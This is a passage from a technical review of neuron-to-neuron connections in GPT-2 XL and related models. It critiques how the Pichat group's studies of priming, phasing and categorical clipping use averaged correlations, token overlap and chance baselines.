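Small changes in the scale also matter when an input is close to zero. If the scale at "claim" were 1.2 instead of 1, the two sources would together contribute 1.57 and the target's input would be −0.13. Centring matters too, because adding 0.1 to each number in A would leave the model's computation unchanged, but the uncentred formula would give a connection strength of 0.73 instead of 0.62.

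### Judging a connection against chance

A connection strength of 0.62 is hard to interpret on its own. Connection strength grows with the lengths of both vectors, so a source with a long write vector will have large connections, positive or negative, to many targets. Dividing c by the two lengths gives the cosine between w and γ⊙r, which measures only how well they align. In the example, the cosine is 0.63 for A and 0.69 for B, so B is better aligned, though its write vector is shorter. Connection strength better indicates how much a source adds, but the cosine is easier to compare with chance.

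The cosine between two randomly oriented vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.025, so a cosine of 0.2 between two neurons chosen in advance would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. In three dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.58, so the example's cosines are unremarkable.

But researchers usually start with a target and look for its strongest sources, rather than choosing the pair in advance. If all 6,400 write vectors in layer 0 had random directions, the ten that aligned best with a given target would have cosines of roughly 0.07 to 0.09. A target's ten strongest sources can therefore have cosines this high even if none of them matter to it. This is a concern for the GPT-2 XL studies, which examine the ten strongest sources of each target.

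Many trained vectors share common directions, so they are not randomly oriented. A simple baseline, which Gurnee and colleagues used for the connections between neurons and attention heads, replaces the write vectors with random Gaussian vectors of the same length. A stricter baseline shuffles the numbers within each real write vector, which keeps their sizes but destroys any match with the read vector. Researchers can also compare a source's connection to one target with its connections to the other 6,399 neurons in the target's layer. If the source connects about as strongly to hundreds of them, its connection to a legal-words neuron is not specific.

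Testing neurons one pair at a time can also miss a real route. The single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found often have many near-duplicates. Twenty near-duplicates in layer 0 could each have a connection of ordinary strength to a target neuron, yet together give it a large input whenever their word occurs.

The model doesn't necessarily use a connection that exceeds the baseline. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model had no layer normalisation, so the products of its weights gave exact direct effects. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder and calculated all of the roughly 331 million connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They estimated how much each connection changed the model's predictions. For a sample, they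 also measured whether removing each connection made the predictions better or worse.

The size of a connection poorly predicted whether it was helpful or harmful, as both kinds occurred at every size. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so it could only make predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute such connections to interference, in which the model packs more connections into the stream than its dimensions can keep separate. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on predictions increased loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error). In other cases the largest connections were the useful ones, as with a feature for Chinese text that promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

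Their units are not neurons, and the model is far smaller than GPT-2 XL. But GPT-2 XL also has far more neurons than residual stream dimensions, so it probably has the same kind of interference. One quick check is whether the two neurons are ever active on the same token. If the source is never active when the target is, even a large positive connection cannot be passing the source's category to the target.

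### Neurons that erase and neurons that preserve

The formula applies to any pair of layers, so a researcher can map the possible connections in a whole model. Kearney did this with cosines for GPT-2 medium and GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, in the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (2023).

In the thesis, Kearney first checked whether read vectors are sensible directions to measure. For properties such as being an adverb, a plural noun or a repeated token, Kearney took 5,000 tokens with the property and 5,000 without it, then tested how well a single direction in GPT-2's stream could separate them. Read vectors did best for most properties. After the attention step in layer 1, the best read vector identified repeated tokens with 94 percent accuracy, against 61 percent for the best single coordinate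 of the stream. The gap was only a few percentage points for identifying tokens near the end of a sentence. There are also four times as many read vectors as coordinates, which makes a high best score more likely.

For most layers, write vectors aligned most strongly with read vectors in the same layer. Kearney had expected the strongest alignment to be with read vectors in the next few layers, and weaker alignment with those further on. Neurons in the same layer cannot feed each other, so the same-layer matches cannot be communication. Many of them were between a neuron's write vector and its own read vector.

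Kearney used the term "erase" neuron for one that writes roughly the opposite of what it reads, and "preserve" neuron for one that writes roughly the same direction. The proposed explanation is that the residual stream works like a limited memory, so the model has to clear out old information to make room for new results and strengthen information that other neurons' outputs would otherwise blur.

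To test this, Kearney looked at a few examples from layer 1 of GPT-2, which seemed to have the highest share of both erase and preserve neurons. After an erase neuron's contribution, the stream varied less along the neuron's read vector and moved closer to zero. Removing the neuron made the MLP's output along that direction track its input much more closely. After a preserve neuron's contribution, the stream spread out along the read vector, and removing the neuron made the correlation between input and output disappear or reverse.

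Some of this follows from the definitions, since a neuron that writes the opposite of what it reads will usually shrink that component. The share of the whole MLP's effect in that direction that came from one neuron is more informative. We can't tell from a few selected examples how common this is, and neither type of neuron erases or preserves perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between a neuron's read and write vectors is rarely above 0.8 or below −0.8. At −0.8, the part of the write vector perpendicular to the read vector is 60 percent as long as the whole write vector, so the neuron also writes something new.

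Erase neurons complicate the measurement of connections across several layers. Suppose a layer-0 neuron writes a "legal" direction that a layer-10 neuron reads, but an erase neuron in layer 4 removes most of it. The connection strength between the first two neurons would be the same without the erase neuron. This is less of a problem between layers 0 and 1, where only one attention step separates the two MLPs. Even there, erase neurons in layer 0 can reduce what the target neuron gets directly from the embedding, which would make the target depend more on the other layer-0 neurons.

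### Negative connections

If the worked example had a third source with a connection strength of −0.3 and an activation of 1 on "claim", the target's input there would fall from 0.185 to −0.115. In the same way, a neuron for sports words could keep a neuron for legal words inactive on "court" in a tennis article, provided attention had already brought in enough context to activate the sports neuron.

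An inactive source adds nothing or almost nothing, whatever the sign of its connection, so its inactivity is different from a positive contribution. However, GELU allows slightly negative activations, which make a small positive contribution when the connection is also negative. With a connection strength of −0.62, this contribution is at most about 0.1.

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* includes an example from GPT-2 small. The study rebuilt first-layer read vectors from word embeddings, then extended the method to later layers by adding the write vectors of earlier neurons and the output vectors of attention heads to the candidates. It had already multiplied the layer-normalisation gain into the read vectors, so its similarities are cosines of the kind described above.

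The negatives of just two write vectors, from neurons 2977 and 1993 in layer 0, were enough to approximate the read vector of neuron 2537 in layer 1. The cosine between their negative sum and the read vector is 0.91. If the two write vectors are equally long and at right angles, their cosines with the read vector average about −0.64, which exceeds in magnitude the threshold of 0.5 that Wang uses for "wires". The study describes neuron 2537 as explained by the non-activation of the two source neurons. This requires the target's bias or other inputs to be high enough to activate it by default, with the two sources switching it off. Its category would then consist of tokens that the two sources do not respond to, and a search for shared tokens would miss the connection.

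The match for neuron 2537 is far better than chance. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and the best two of 50,000 randomly oriented vectors, added together, would have a cosine of only about 0.2 with a given read vector. The study's broader results are weaker. It reached a cosine of at least 0.3 for 30 to 50 percent of neurons in the middle layers and for most neurons in the first and last layers, usually with sums of up to 40 vectors. The best 40 of 50,000 random vectors would reach about 0.6. Trained vectors are not random, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a cosine of 0.3 from a sum of 40 is little evidence of a circuit.

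Other neurons in the study matched mainly attention outputs. The read vector of neuron 1073 in layer 1 had a cosine of 0.72 with a combination of vectors from three layer-1 attention heads, one added and two subtracted. The study found no later neuron strongly influenced by neuron 12 in the first layer, which responds to tokens including "CNN", "NBC" and "TRUMP".

Negative connections can also determine which tokens a unit responds to when its positive input is the same for all of them. Turner, Wu and Batson describe a feature that responds strongly to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive connections came from positions in the text, but attention also supplied position information, and the two nearly cancelled out. A list of the strongest positive connections would therefore have wrongly suggested that position controlled the feature. The direct connection from the line-break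 token was weakly positive, and those from other whitespace tokens were strongly negative. Attention gave line breaks and other whitespace similar amounts of input, but the negative connections meant that other whitespace needed more input to activate the feature.

### Neurons with two read vectors

GPT-2's neurons have one read vector each, but many newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two. For a normalised stream x, a gated neuron of the most common type adds

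$$\mathrm{Swish}(r_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(r_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x)\; w$$

to the stream. Swish is a function much like GELU. A source therefore has two connection strengths to a gated target, one for each read vector, and the target multiplies the two results.

The sign of a connection therefore no longer determines whether the source raises or lowers the target's activation. Suppose a source adds 0.5 to the target's second input, r_in · x. If the gate input is 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the target's activation rises by 0.88. If the gate input is −3, Swish gives −0.14 and the activation falls by 0.07. Other parts of the model set the gate input, so a connection's effect can change from token to token.

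Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show in *GLUScope* that the weights of a gated neuron can be misleading. They recorded the activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and sorted them by the signs of the neuron's two inputs. One neuron in the last layer writes a direction close to the output vector for "again", while both its read vectors point roughly the opposite way. For this neuron, 67.7 percent of the activations had a positive gate input and a negative second input, and so were negative. Because the read vectors are so similar, one would expect the two inputs to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive.

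The neuron's clearest pattern was in the 17 percent of cases where both inputs were negative. The strongest of these were often at tokens such as "once", where "again" was a plausible next word. Multiplying two negative inputs gives a positive activation, so the neuron promoted "again" there. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's full range was −5.12 to 3.48. A list of its highest and lowest activations would have left them out, and the weights alone had suggested a different pattern.

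## Whether tokens active in source neurons also activate the target

A strong connection means that a source neuron could pass on its category, but only recorded activations can show whether the target is active on the same tokens. *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, posted by Pichat and colleagues in December 2024, compared activations for every neuron in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and reported correlations between .94 and .999, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of these correlations describe averages over thousands of neurons, where a weak relation in each neuron is enough to produce values that would be very surprising for a single neuron.

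### Ten sources for each target

For each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1, the researchers selected the ten layer-0 neurons most strongly connected to it, giving 64,000 source–target pairs. They defined each neuron's category as its 100 core tokens. All the data came from OpenAI's public release, and the researchers did not switch off or change anything in the model. The study can therefore show that source and target activations are associated, but not that one causes the other.

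For each target neuron, the group ranked the core tokens by activation, from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest). They then looked for what the high-ranking tokens had in common. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of two lists and equals 1 when the orders are identical. They chose it because much of the data wasn't normally distributed and because outliers affect it less.

The hypotheses come from a simplified formula for a neuron's input on token t, which includes only the neurons of the previous layer:

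$$z(t) = \sum_i c_i\, a_i(t) + b$$

Here c is the connection strength of source neuron i and a is its activation. The group writes w for c and x for a, and names one factor after each part of the formula.

| Factor | Part of the formula | Measure for each core token of a target | Correlation with the token's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Source activation (x) | Sum of the token's activations in the ten sources | .94 |
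| Categorical attention | Connection strength (w) | Sum of the connection strengths of the sources that share the token | .999 |
| Phasing | The addition (Σ) | Number of sources that share the token | .989 overall, .976 on average per target |

A source "shares" a token here if the token is among its own 100 core tokens. The group calls these taken tokens.

The term "priming" comes from psychology, where reading "doctor" makes people faster at recognising "nurse" a moment later. In this test on GPT-2 XL, the source and target neurons process the same token, one layer apart, and nothing carries over from one word to the next. The prediction is that a token that strongly activates the sources will also strongly activate the target.

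Categorical attention is harder to test because a connection strength is the same for every token, so by itself it can't explain why "court" activates a target neuron more than "statute" does. The researchers could include it in the test only because they added up, for each token, the connection strengths of the source neurons that share that token, which gives a sum that differs between tokens.

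The group ranked each target's ten sources by connection strength. This rank has a correlation of .989 with the average number of taken tokens, so more strongly connected sources tend to share more tokens with the target. The rank also has a correlation of .988 with the spread of the taken tokens' activations in the target. The group takes this second result as a sign that a strong connection helps the target tell tokens apart, much as people notice finer differences in a feature they are attending to.

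The spread has a simpler explanation. The group measured it as the range from the lowest activation to the highest, which tends to grow with the number of tokens. If activations were scattered evenly along a scale, two tokens would cover a third of it on average and eight tokens would cover 78 percent. Stronger sources share more tokens, so their taken tokens would cover a wider range even if connection strength had no effect on how well the target separates them.

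### Managers, knives and mortars

The group illustrates two ways sources can combine. In complementation, each source supplies different tokens. One source of a target has "manager" among its core tokens, and another has the football managers "Wenger", "Klopp" and "Mourinho". The target's category includes all of these tokens. In intersection, several sources supply the same tokens. One source might respond to weapons, such as "gun", "bomb" and "grenade", and another to kitchen tools, such as "spatula" and "colander". Both would respond to "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver", so the target would get input from both sources for those tokens.

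The same sum can produce complementation or intersection, depending on the target's bias. Suppose one source neuron responds to weapons and another to kitchen tools, and each adds 1 to the target's input on every token in its category. The input is then 1 for "gun" and "spatula" and 2 for "knife". A bias of −0.5 changes these inputs to 0.5 and 1.5, so the target is active on all the weapons and kitchen tools, and most active on tokens that are both. With a bias of −1.5, the input is positive only for "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver". Complementation and intersection therefore come from the same mechanism, and a target can show both at once.

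"Mortar" also shows a problem with using average activations, because it is one token with two main meanings. Suppose the weapons source has an activation of 4 on "mortar" in war reports and 0 in recipes, the kitchen source does the opposite, and half of the token's occurrences are in recipes and half in war reports. Both sources then average 2, which could put "mortar" on both lists of core tokens, although they are never active on the same occurrence. If both connection strengths are 0.5, the target's input from them is always 2. If both sources instead had an activation of 4 on the same half of the occurrences and 0 on the rest, their averages would be the same, but the input would be 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise. With a bias of −2.5, the target would activate only in the second case. Phasing is supposed to result from sources being active together, but a count of shared core tokens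 doesn't show whether they are.

The examples of complementation cover a very wide range of relations:

- the same root, as in "manager" and "managerial"
- related meanings, as in "listen" and "sound"
- opposite meanings, as in "love" and "hate"
- shared letters, as in "Said" and "id"
- the same length, as in "cv" and "fx"
- a cultural link, as in "ObamaCare" and "Congress"

There is also a class for tokens with no link a person would see. With a list like this, almost any two tokens count as complementary. The group presents the examples only as illustrations, and they are useful for that, but they are not evidence that sources contribute parts that belong together.

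### Three versions of one count

The three measures overlap. Phasing counts the sources that share a token, and categorical attention adds up the connection strengths of those same sources. If a target's ten strongest connections are similar in size, categorical attention is roughly phasing multiplied by a constant. Shuffling the strengths among the ten sources and repeating the test could show whether the strengths matter. If the correlation stayed near .999, it would be due to the count.

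Priming may also be close to a count of the sources that share the token. The group describes every source activation in this test as zero or above. GELU neurons can have slightly negative averages, so the group probably entered a zero whenever a token was missing from a source's list of top tokens. Only the sources that share the token would then contribute to the sum over ten sources.

The group also combined the three factors in a linear regression, which estimates the effect of each on a token's rank while holding the others constant. The standardised coefficients were .86 for phasing, .56 for categorical attention and .65 for priming. On their own, the factors had r² values of .74, .75 and .54, respectively. The group concluded that all three contribute comparably, but called the results only illustrative, because the regression's errors weren't normally distributed, there were outliers,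 and they suspected that the three factors were highly correlated.

The regression's three predictors are almost certainly correlated, because it includes only tokens that at least one source shares, and the predictors are the number of sharing sources, their summed connection strengths and their summed activations. A token shared by one source with a connection strength of 0.6 and an activation of 2 has the values 1, 0.6 and 2. If three such sources share it, the values are 3, 1.8 and 6. Because the three values rise together, the regression has little information for separating their effects.

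Another problem is that these coefficients can't come from a single ordinary regression in which every variable is standardised in the usual way. If the predictors were uncorrelated, coefficients of this size would account for .86² + .56² + .65² = 1.48 times the variance in token rank, and the maximum is 1. Positive correlations between the predictors would push the figure higher. The comparison between the factors is therefore best set aside.

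None of the three measures is the weighted sum. The group had the connection strengths and activations, so it could have tested the formula more directly by multiplying each source neuron's activation by its connection strength and adding the products.

### How averaging raises a correlation

The priming correlation of .94 appears to be calculated from 100 points, one for each rank. Each point is the mean source activation, across the targets, of the tokens at that rank. Averaging this way removes most of the differences between targets before the correlation is computed.

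Suppose the correlation between a token's rank and its source activation is only 0.1 in every target. Rank then accounts for 1 percent of the variance in source activation, and everything else, treated here as noise, accounts for 99 percent. If all targets have the same slope, averaging 6,400 of them leaves the trend as it was. If their noise is independent, its variance falls by a factor of 6,400. The correlation between rank and the averages is

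$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99/6400}} \approx 0.992$$

With fewer targets, the effect is smaller but still large:

| Targets averaged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 6,400 | 0.99 |

The same calculation also works backwards. Under these assumptions, a correlation of .94 between averages requires a correlation of only about 0.03 in each target. The .999 for categorical attention requires more, roughly 0.2 to 0.4, because a value so close to 1 allows very little noise.

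Real targets won't fit these assumptions exactly. Some of the noise will be common to many targets, and averaging doesn't remove shared noise, so the correlations within targets may be higher than these estimates. The slopes will also differ between targets, and the averages reflect only the mean slope. If the correlation were 0.3 in half of the targets and −0.1 in the other half, the averages would still correlate at about .99, even though the correlation would be negative in 3,200 targets.

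The group reports p < .001 for these correlations, so the average trend is very unlikely to be flat, but p-values don't measure how closely the tokens of one target follow that trend. The group also plotted one example neuron for priming and one for categorical attention, and describes the relation in both as less pronounced than in the full data.

A later study by the same group, *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, better shows how far averages and individual neurons can differ. It measures how close a layer-1 neuron's core tokens are, in GPT-2 XL's embeddings, to the tokens the neuron shares with its sources. When the group averaged 612 neurons into one "average neuron", closeness rose very regularly with activation, with rank correlations of .78 to .85 (Kendall's τ, which is usually lower than Spearman's ρ). The group also compared the ten most active core tokens with the ten least active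 in each of 614 individual neurons. The most active tokens were closer in 78 percent of the neurons, but the difference was statistically significant in only 22.8 percent. Mean closeness was .427 for the most active tokens and .399 for the least active.

The two tests aren't identical, and comparing ten tokens with ten others will miss many small differences. Still, the average neuron showed a very regular trend, while the difference in single neurons was small and often undetectable. The group acknowledges that averaging could have artificially created the pattern in another of its averaged analyses, and plots several individual neurons as a check.

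Researchers in other fields have also found that averaging can inflate correlations. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization*, a neuroscience paper on brain rhythms and reaction times, rejects grouping trials and averaging within each group because this would "arbitrarily inflate" the correlation. In psychology, *More Voodoo Correlations* (2012) discusses how average-based measures inflate correlations.

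*Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a method that avoids averaging. It fits parallel lines, one for each participant's data, and measures how closely the data follow them. In GPT-2 XL, each target would be a participant and its core tokens would be the data points. It would be simpler to calculate one correlation per target from its individual tokens and publish all 6,400 values, which would also show how many are negative.

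### The correlation of .976 for single targets

The phasing test seems to answer this objection, because the group ran it separately for each target. The correlations averaged .976, and 99.45 percent were positive and 99.40 percent statistically significant. If these values describe individual tokens, the number of sources that share a token predicts its rank in the target almost perfectly.

They probably don't, because the counts have too many ties. A token's rank in the target can be anything from 1 to 100, but the number of sources that share it is a whole number from 0 to 10, and usually a small one. Tokens with the same count can't match a full ranking, and this limits how high Spearman's ρ can be. With n tokens in groups of equal count, where t is the size of each group, the highest possible value is

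$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{n^3 - n}}$$

A target might have 60 core tokens that no source shares, 25 that one source shares, 10 that two share and 5 that three share. Even if every token shared by more sources were more active than every token shared by fewer, ρ would be only .88. Leaving out the 60 unshared tokens would lower this maximum to .86.

For a target to reach .976 with all its core tokens included, no more than 36 of them can have the same count. At least 64 would therefore have to be shared with one or more of the ten sources and spread over several different counts. Few targets seem to have so much overlap. In *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025), 54,993 of the 64,000 source–target pairs have fewer than six core tokens in common. A target whose ten sources are all in such pairs has at most 50 taken tokens, which limits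 ρ to about .94, and in practice to much less because most of those tokens will have a count of 1. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, only 614 of the 6,400 targets met the selection criteria of at least three sources with six or more taken tokens each and at least 40 different taken tokens in total.

More likely, the group first averaged the activations of all tokens with the same count, then correlated these averages with the counts. The article's description of the test doesn't specify this step, but it would explain the result. The example above would have only four averages, for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and if they rose with the count, ρ would be exactly 1. Averaging could also explain why nearly all the correlations were significant. By default, SciPy, which the group used, gives a p-value of zero for three or more points in perfect order, whereas an exact two-sided test on four such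 points gives .083.

If the group did this, the averages would have to be in the right order in the great majority of targets, so the trend would not be due to a few extreme neurons. But .976 would describe the order of only a handful of averages, and individual tokens could be scattered widely around them.

The correlations based on the ranking of the ten sources raise a similar question, because they use only ten ranks. The group reports a ρ of .988 for the spread of activations, which is the value ten averages give when a single neighbouring pair is out of order.

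For phasing across all the data, the group reports that activation in the target rises steeply with the first few sources that share a token, then levels off. Under the formula, however, each additional source with the same connection strength and activation adds the same amount to the input. If the curve shows ranks, the scale may cause part of the levelling, because a token can't rise above rank 100. Few tokens will be shared by eight or nine sources, so the right-hand end of the curve also rests on much less data.

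### Tokens and sources outside the tests

The tests for priming and categorical attention include a target's core token only if it is active in at least one of the ten sources. This excludes the cases that would count most against the hypothesis, which are tokens that strongly activate the target but none of the ten sources. For these tokens, the activation must come from the target's other inputs. The proportion of such tokens would show how much of a target's category the ten sources leave unexplained, and the main correlations do not measure it.

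The tests start from the target's core tokens, so they also leave out tokens that activate a source but not the target. In the 86 percent of pairs with fewer than six taken tokens, at least 95 of the source's 100 core tokens aren't among the target's core tokens. For example, a source might have an activation of 3 on 100 legal words, with the target highly active on four of them. Those four could fit the priming hypothesis perfectly, but the tests would leave out the other 96.

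The group studied only the ten strongest positive connections to each target, so the results can't show whether weak or negative connections behave differently. They could also have compared these sources with ten random layer 0 neurons for each target. If tokens that activate the target also tended to activate the random neurons, the overlap would have little to do with the connection.

Fiedler (2011), in *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, discusses a related problem in brain imaging, where researchers sometimes select small regions because their activity correlates strongly with some measure, then report that correlation. Fiedler argues that selective sampling is also a problem outside neuroscience. The GPT-2 XL study is less circular because the group selected source neurons by their weights, not by the overlap they were measuring. However, it still covers only the 64,000 connections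 most likely to show an effect, out of about 41 million between the two layers.

Selecting only the top tokens can also lower the measured correlation, because correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of activations. The 614 neurons described above had a mean activation of 1.38 on their ten least active core tokens and 3.02 on their ten most active. The relation within a single target might look stronger if the tests included the tens of thousands of tokens that barely activate it.

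### What the addition guarantees

Some positive relation was to be expected before anyone looked at the data. Let S be the part of a target's input that comes from its ten strongest sources and R everything else. The input is their sum, and its covariance with S is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S + R,\; S) = \mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Cov}(R, S)$$

The first term is positive whenever the sources are more active on some tokens than on others. The whole expression can be zero or negative only if the rest of the input tends to cancel what the sources add. GELU preserves the order of inputs above about −0.75, so it keeps the active tokens in that order.

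A positive correlation therefore mainly confirms that the model adds up its inputs, which its architecture already guarantees. It also rules out the possibility that "erase" neurons, attention or the embedding widely cancel the source neurons' effects.

The size of the relation is more informative. If R is unrelated to S, the correlation between the target's input and the ten sources' contribution is

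$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(R)}}$$

If the ten sources account for 1 percent of the variance in a target's input, the correlation across individual targets is 0.1, and the sources would barely influence the target's category. If they account for half the variance, the correlation is 0.71, and they would largely determine the category. Averaging over 6,400 targets with independent noise would raise these correlations to about 0.99 and 0.9999, so both would look like extremely strong effects.

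### What the overlap does establish

The best evidence in these studies may be the count of taken tokens. Two lists of 100 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would share 0.2 tokens on average, and we would not expect even one pair in 64,000 to share six. The Pichat group found 9,007 such pairs. The overlap between strongly connected neurons in the first two layers is therefore real, although it is large in only a minority of pairs.

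In the study, the overlap also follows a trend across layer 1 as a whole. On average, a target's most active core tokens are more active in its main sources, and more of those sources share them. Stronger sources also share more tokens with the target. This last result is the most direct evidence on whether categories pass along connections, because it compares sources of the same target. It would be stronger still if the group had extended the ranking beyond the top ten.

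Pichat and colleagues accurately describe each result as compatible with their hypothesis, but their conclusion goes further and calls priming, attention and phasing "causal" factors. The later papers build on that wording. In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) write that the three causal factors drive the extraction of smaller categories from the sources, citing the December 2024 study. That study changed no activations. The formula does make source activations a cause of the target's input, but their effect could be too small to matter, and the correlations don't measure its size.

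Even the link between connection strength and token overlap could come from the embedding. Some source neurons, such as Kearney's "preserve" neurons, write back roughly the direction they read. A source like this will connect most strongly to targets that read the same direction, and those targets might share many of its core tokens even if the source contributed nothing to their activation.

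## Which part of a source category reaches the target

Neuron 121 in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL is highly active on words for unproven claims, such as "allegedly" and "claimed". One of its strongest sources, neuron 3721 in layer 0, responds to legal words more generally. Some of the source's core tokens are also core tokens of the target (the "taken" tokens), and the rest are not (the "left" tokens). In 2025, the Pichat group published several studies of how the two groups differ, using the same two layers and public data as before.

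The group calls the process "clipping", after the way an image editor cuts a figure out of its background. The data are only lists of tokens, and a token "passes" from source to target if it is on both lists, although the term suggests that the target picks something out of the source.

### Neuron 121 and its sources

In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat and colleagues describe neuron 121 and three of its strongest sources. GPT-4o sorted each source's core tokens into clusters. For neuron 3721, one of these sources, the clusters were legal terms ("patent", "liability"), accusations ("allegation", "disputed"), claims and charges ("claim", "billing"), legal actions ("lawsuit", "sue") and legal roles ("defendant", "plaintiff"). The paper's examples of tokens that pass to neuron 121 come only from the accusations cluster and the claims and charges cluster.

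| Source neuron | Label | Examples of taken tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3721 | Legal concepts | "claim", "allegedly", "claimed", "allege", "accusation", "charges" |
| 6356 | Document elements | "claim", "allegedly", "claimed", "allege", "infamous", "notorious", "rumor" |
| 5207 | Linguistic elements | "claim", "allegedly" |

"Claim" and "allegedly" are core tokens of all three sources, while "purported", "reportedly", "alleged" and "alleges" are core tokens of two. The labels of neurons 6356 and 5207 have no apparent connection to allegations, so someone who searched for sources of neuron 121 by label would find the first source but miss these two.

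The group stresses that the taken tokens of neuron 3721 do not match any one of its five clusters. They conclude that the target constructs a new category instead of receiving an existing one, and compare this to Jean Piaget's theory that people form abstract concepts by reorganising their own mental operations. But the clusters come from a language model that had to produce exactly five. With a different prompt, the model could have grouped "accusation", "allegation" and "claim" together, and the taken tokens would then have looked like an existing cluster.

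"Charges" can refer to a crime or a hotel bill, and average activations cannot show whether neuron 121 responds to both. If a target neuron responded to the same tokens as its source but only in crime reports, their lists of core tokens would look much the same.

### The tokens left behind

Target neuron 49, labeled "catastrophic phenomena", has core tokens that include "catastrophic", "havoc", "katrina", "insurgents" and "taliban". One of its sources, neuron 6255, covers current affairs. The tokens that pass from it to neuron 49 include "qaida", "nightmare", "malware" and "ransomware", and have the label "disasters and threats".

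The left tokens don't fit this description. They include "typhoon", "tornado", "wildfire", "armageddon", "Hezbollah" and "irma" (presumably the 2017 hurricane). If the target responded to disasters and threats in general, these should have passed too. So either the label is too broad or something other than meaning separates "qaida" from "Hezbollah".

The cut-off at 100 tokens may be part of the reason. A left token only has to fall outside the target's top 100, so it can still be active there. If "tornado" were the 150th most active of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, it would be in the top 0.3 percent and still count as left. The average activation of left tokens in the target would be more informative than a yes-or-no division, especially if compared with the average for random tokens.

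Target neuron 21 receives "Super", "Hyper" and "turbo" from one of its sources, but not "superhuman", "superpower", "supers", "extra" or "mini". Neither shared spelling nor shared meaning is enough to predict which tokens reach the target.

Labels can also hide what different kinds of token have in common. The group presents target neuron 1, "cultural and social contexts", as drawing three quite distinct kinds of token from its sources: one supplies Latin American and Spanish names and places ("Argentine", "Luis", "Juan"), another supplies words about employment ("transfer", "stint", "incub"), and the third supplies football words ("goalkeeper", "relegation", "Southampton"). Most of these tokens would fit a neuron for football reports, since footballers have transfers and stints at clubs, and many are named Luis or Juan. The sources would then be supplying parts of one ordinary category.

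The division is easier to see in other cases. One source covers health insurance among other things, and its tokens "insured", "deductible", "subsidy" and "obamacare" pass to target neuron 10. Another source covers sound, and its tokens "listen", "Audio" and "Speakers" pass to one target, but the technical terms "kHz", "dB" and "Codec" do not. The group picked these examples, so they don't show how common such clear cases are.

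### How much two lists overlap

Of the 64,000 source–target pairs, 86 percent have fewer than six taken tokens. In *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat and colleagues call this "selectivity", meaning that a target extracts only a small part of each source's category.

The significance test compares the 86 percent with an expected 5 percent, which assumes that nearly all pairs should share at least six tokens. Nothing about the model justifies that assumption. Two random lists would share only about 0.2 tokens on average, so the surprising result is that 9,007 pairs share six or more.

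The figure of 0.2 may be too low because it assumes that every token is equally likely to be a core token. Some tokens may be on many neurons' lists, for example because they are so rare in the text that a few unusual occurrences determine their average. Suppose only 5,000 tokens appeared on any list, all equally often. Two unrelated neurons would then share two tokens on average, and roughly 1,000 of 64,000 random pairs would share six or more. This is far below 9,007, so the overlap probably isn't due to a few tokens that appear on many lists.

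Neither the clipping paper nor the restructuring paper reports any random or weakly connected pairs, which would have provided this baseline directly. The clipping paper mentions a "control neuron 3000", but this is an example of a target with a strongly connected source.

The threshold of six is also a poor measure of selectivity. The paper uses it because one of its statistical tests needs groups of more than five. A pair that shares five tokens has 25 times the overlap expected by chance, but the paper counts it as evidence of selectivity and does not separate it from pairs that share none.

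### Whether the taken tokens belong together

If a target extracts a specific part of the source's category, the tokens it takes should be more alike than the source's core tokens as a whole. Pichat and colleagues tested this in the 9,007 pairs where the target took at least six tokens, measuring similarity by the cosine between embeddings. They repeated the test with embeddings from two other models, one from Alibaba and one from the BERT family.

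| Embeddings | Mean similarity, taken tokens | Mean similarity, all core tokens of the source | Pairs where taken tokens are more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | .537 | .399 | 95% |
| Alibaba | .681 | .585 | 93% |
| BERT | .907 | .892 | 68% |

The left tokens had an average similarity of .394 in GPT-2 XL's embeddings, almost the same as the whole list's average, which is unsurprising since they make up most of the list.

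The most convincing result in the clipping study is that the taken tokens were more alike than the source's whole list of core tokens in 95 percent of pairs. A random subset would be about as alike as the whole list on average, so it would be more alike in only roughly half of the pairs. The taken tokens are clearly not a random subset. High activation in the source doesn't seem to explain the difference of .14 either. In the group's study of intra-neuronal attention, the most active quarter of a layer-0 neuron's core tokens was only about .04 more alike than the least active quarter.

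The group thinks the results with the other embeddings are weaker because those models are less able to capture GPT-2's categories. But most of the weakness with Alibaba's embeddings comes from the scale, since an average similarity of .585 leaves less room for improvement. The taken tokens close 23 percent of the gap between the source's average and a perfect similarity of 1 in GPT-2 XL's embeddings, 23 percent in Alibaba's and 14 percent in BERT's. The taken tokens are therefore alike in ways that an unrelated model's embeddings also capture.

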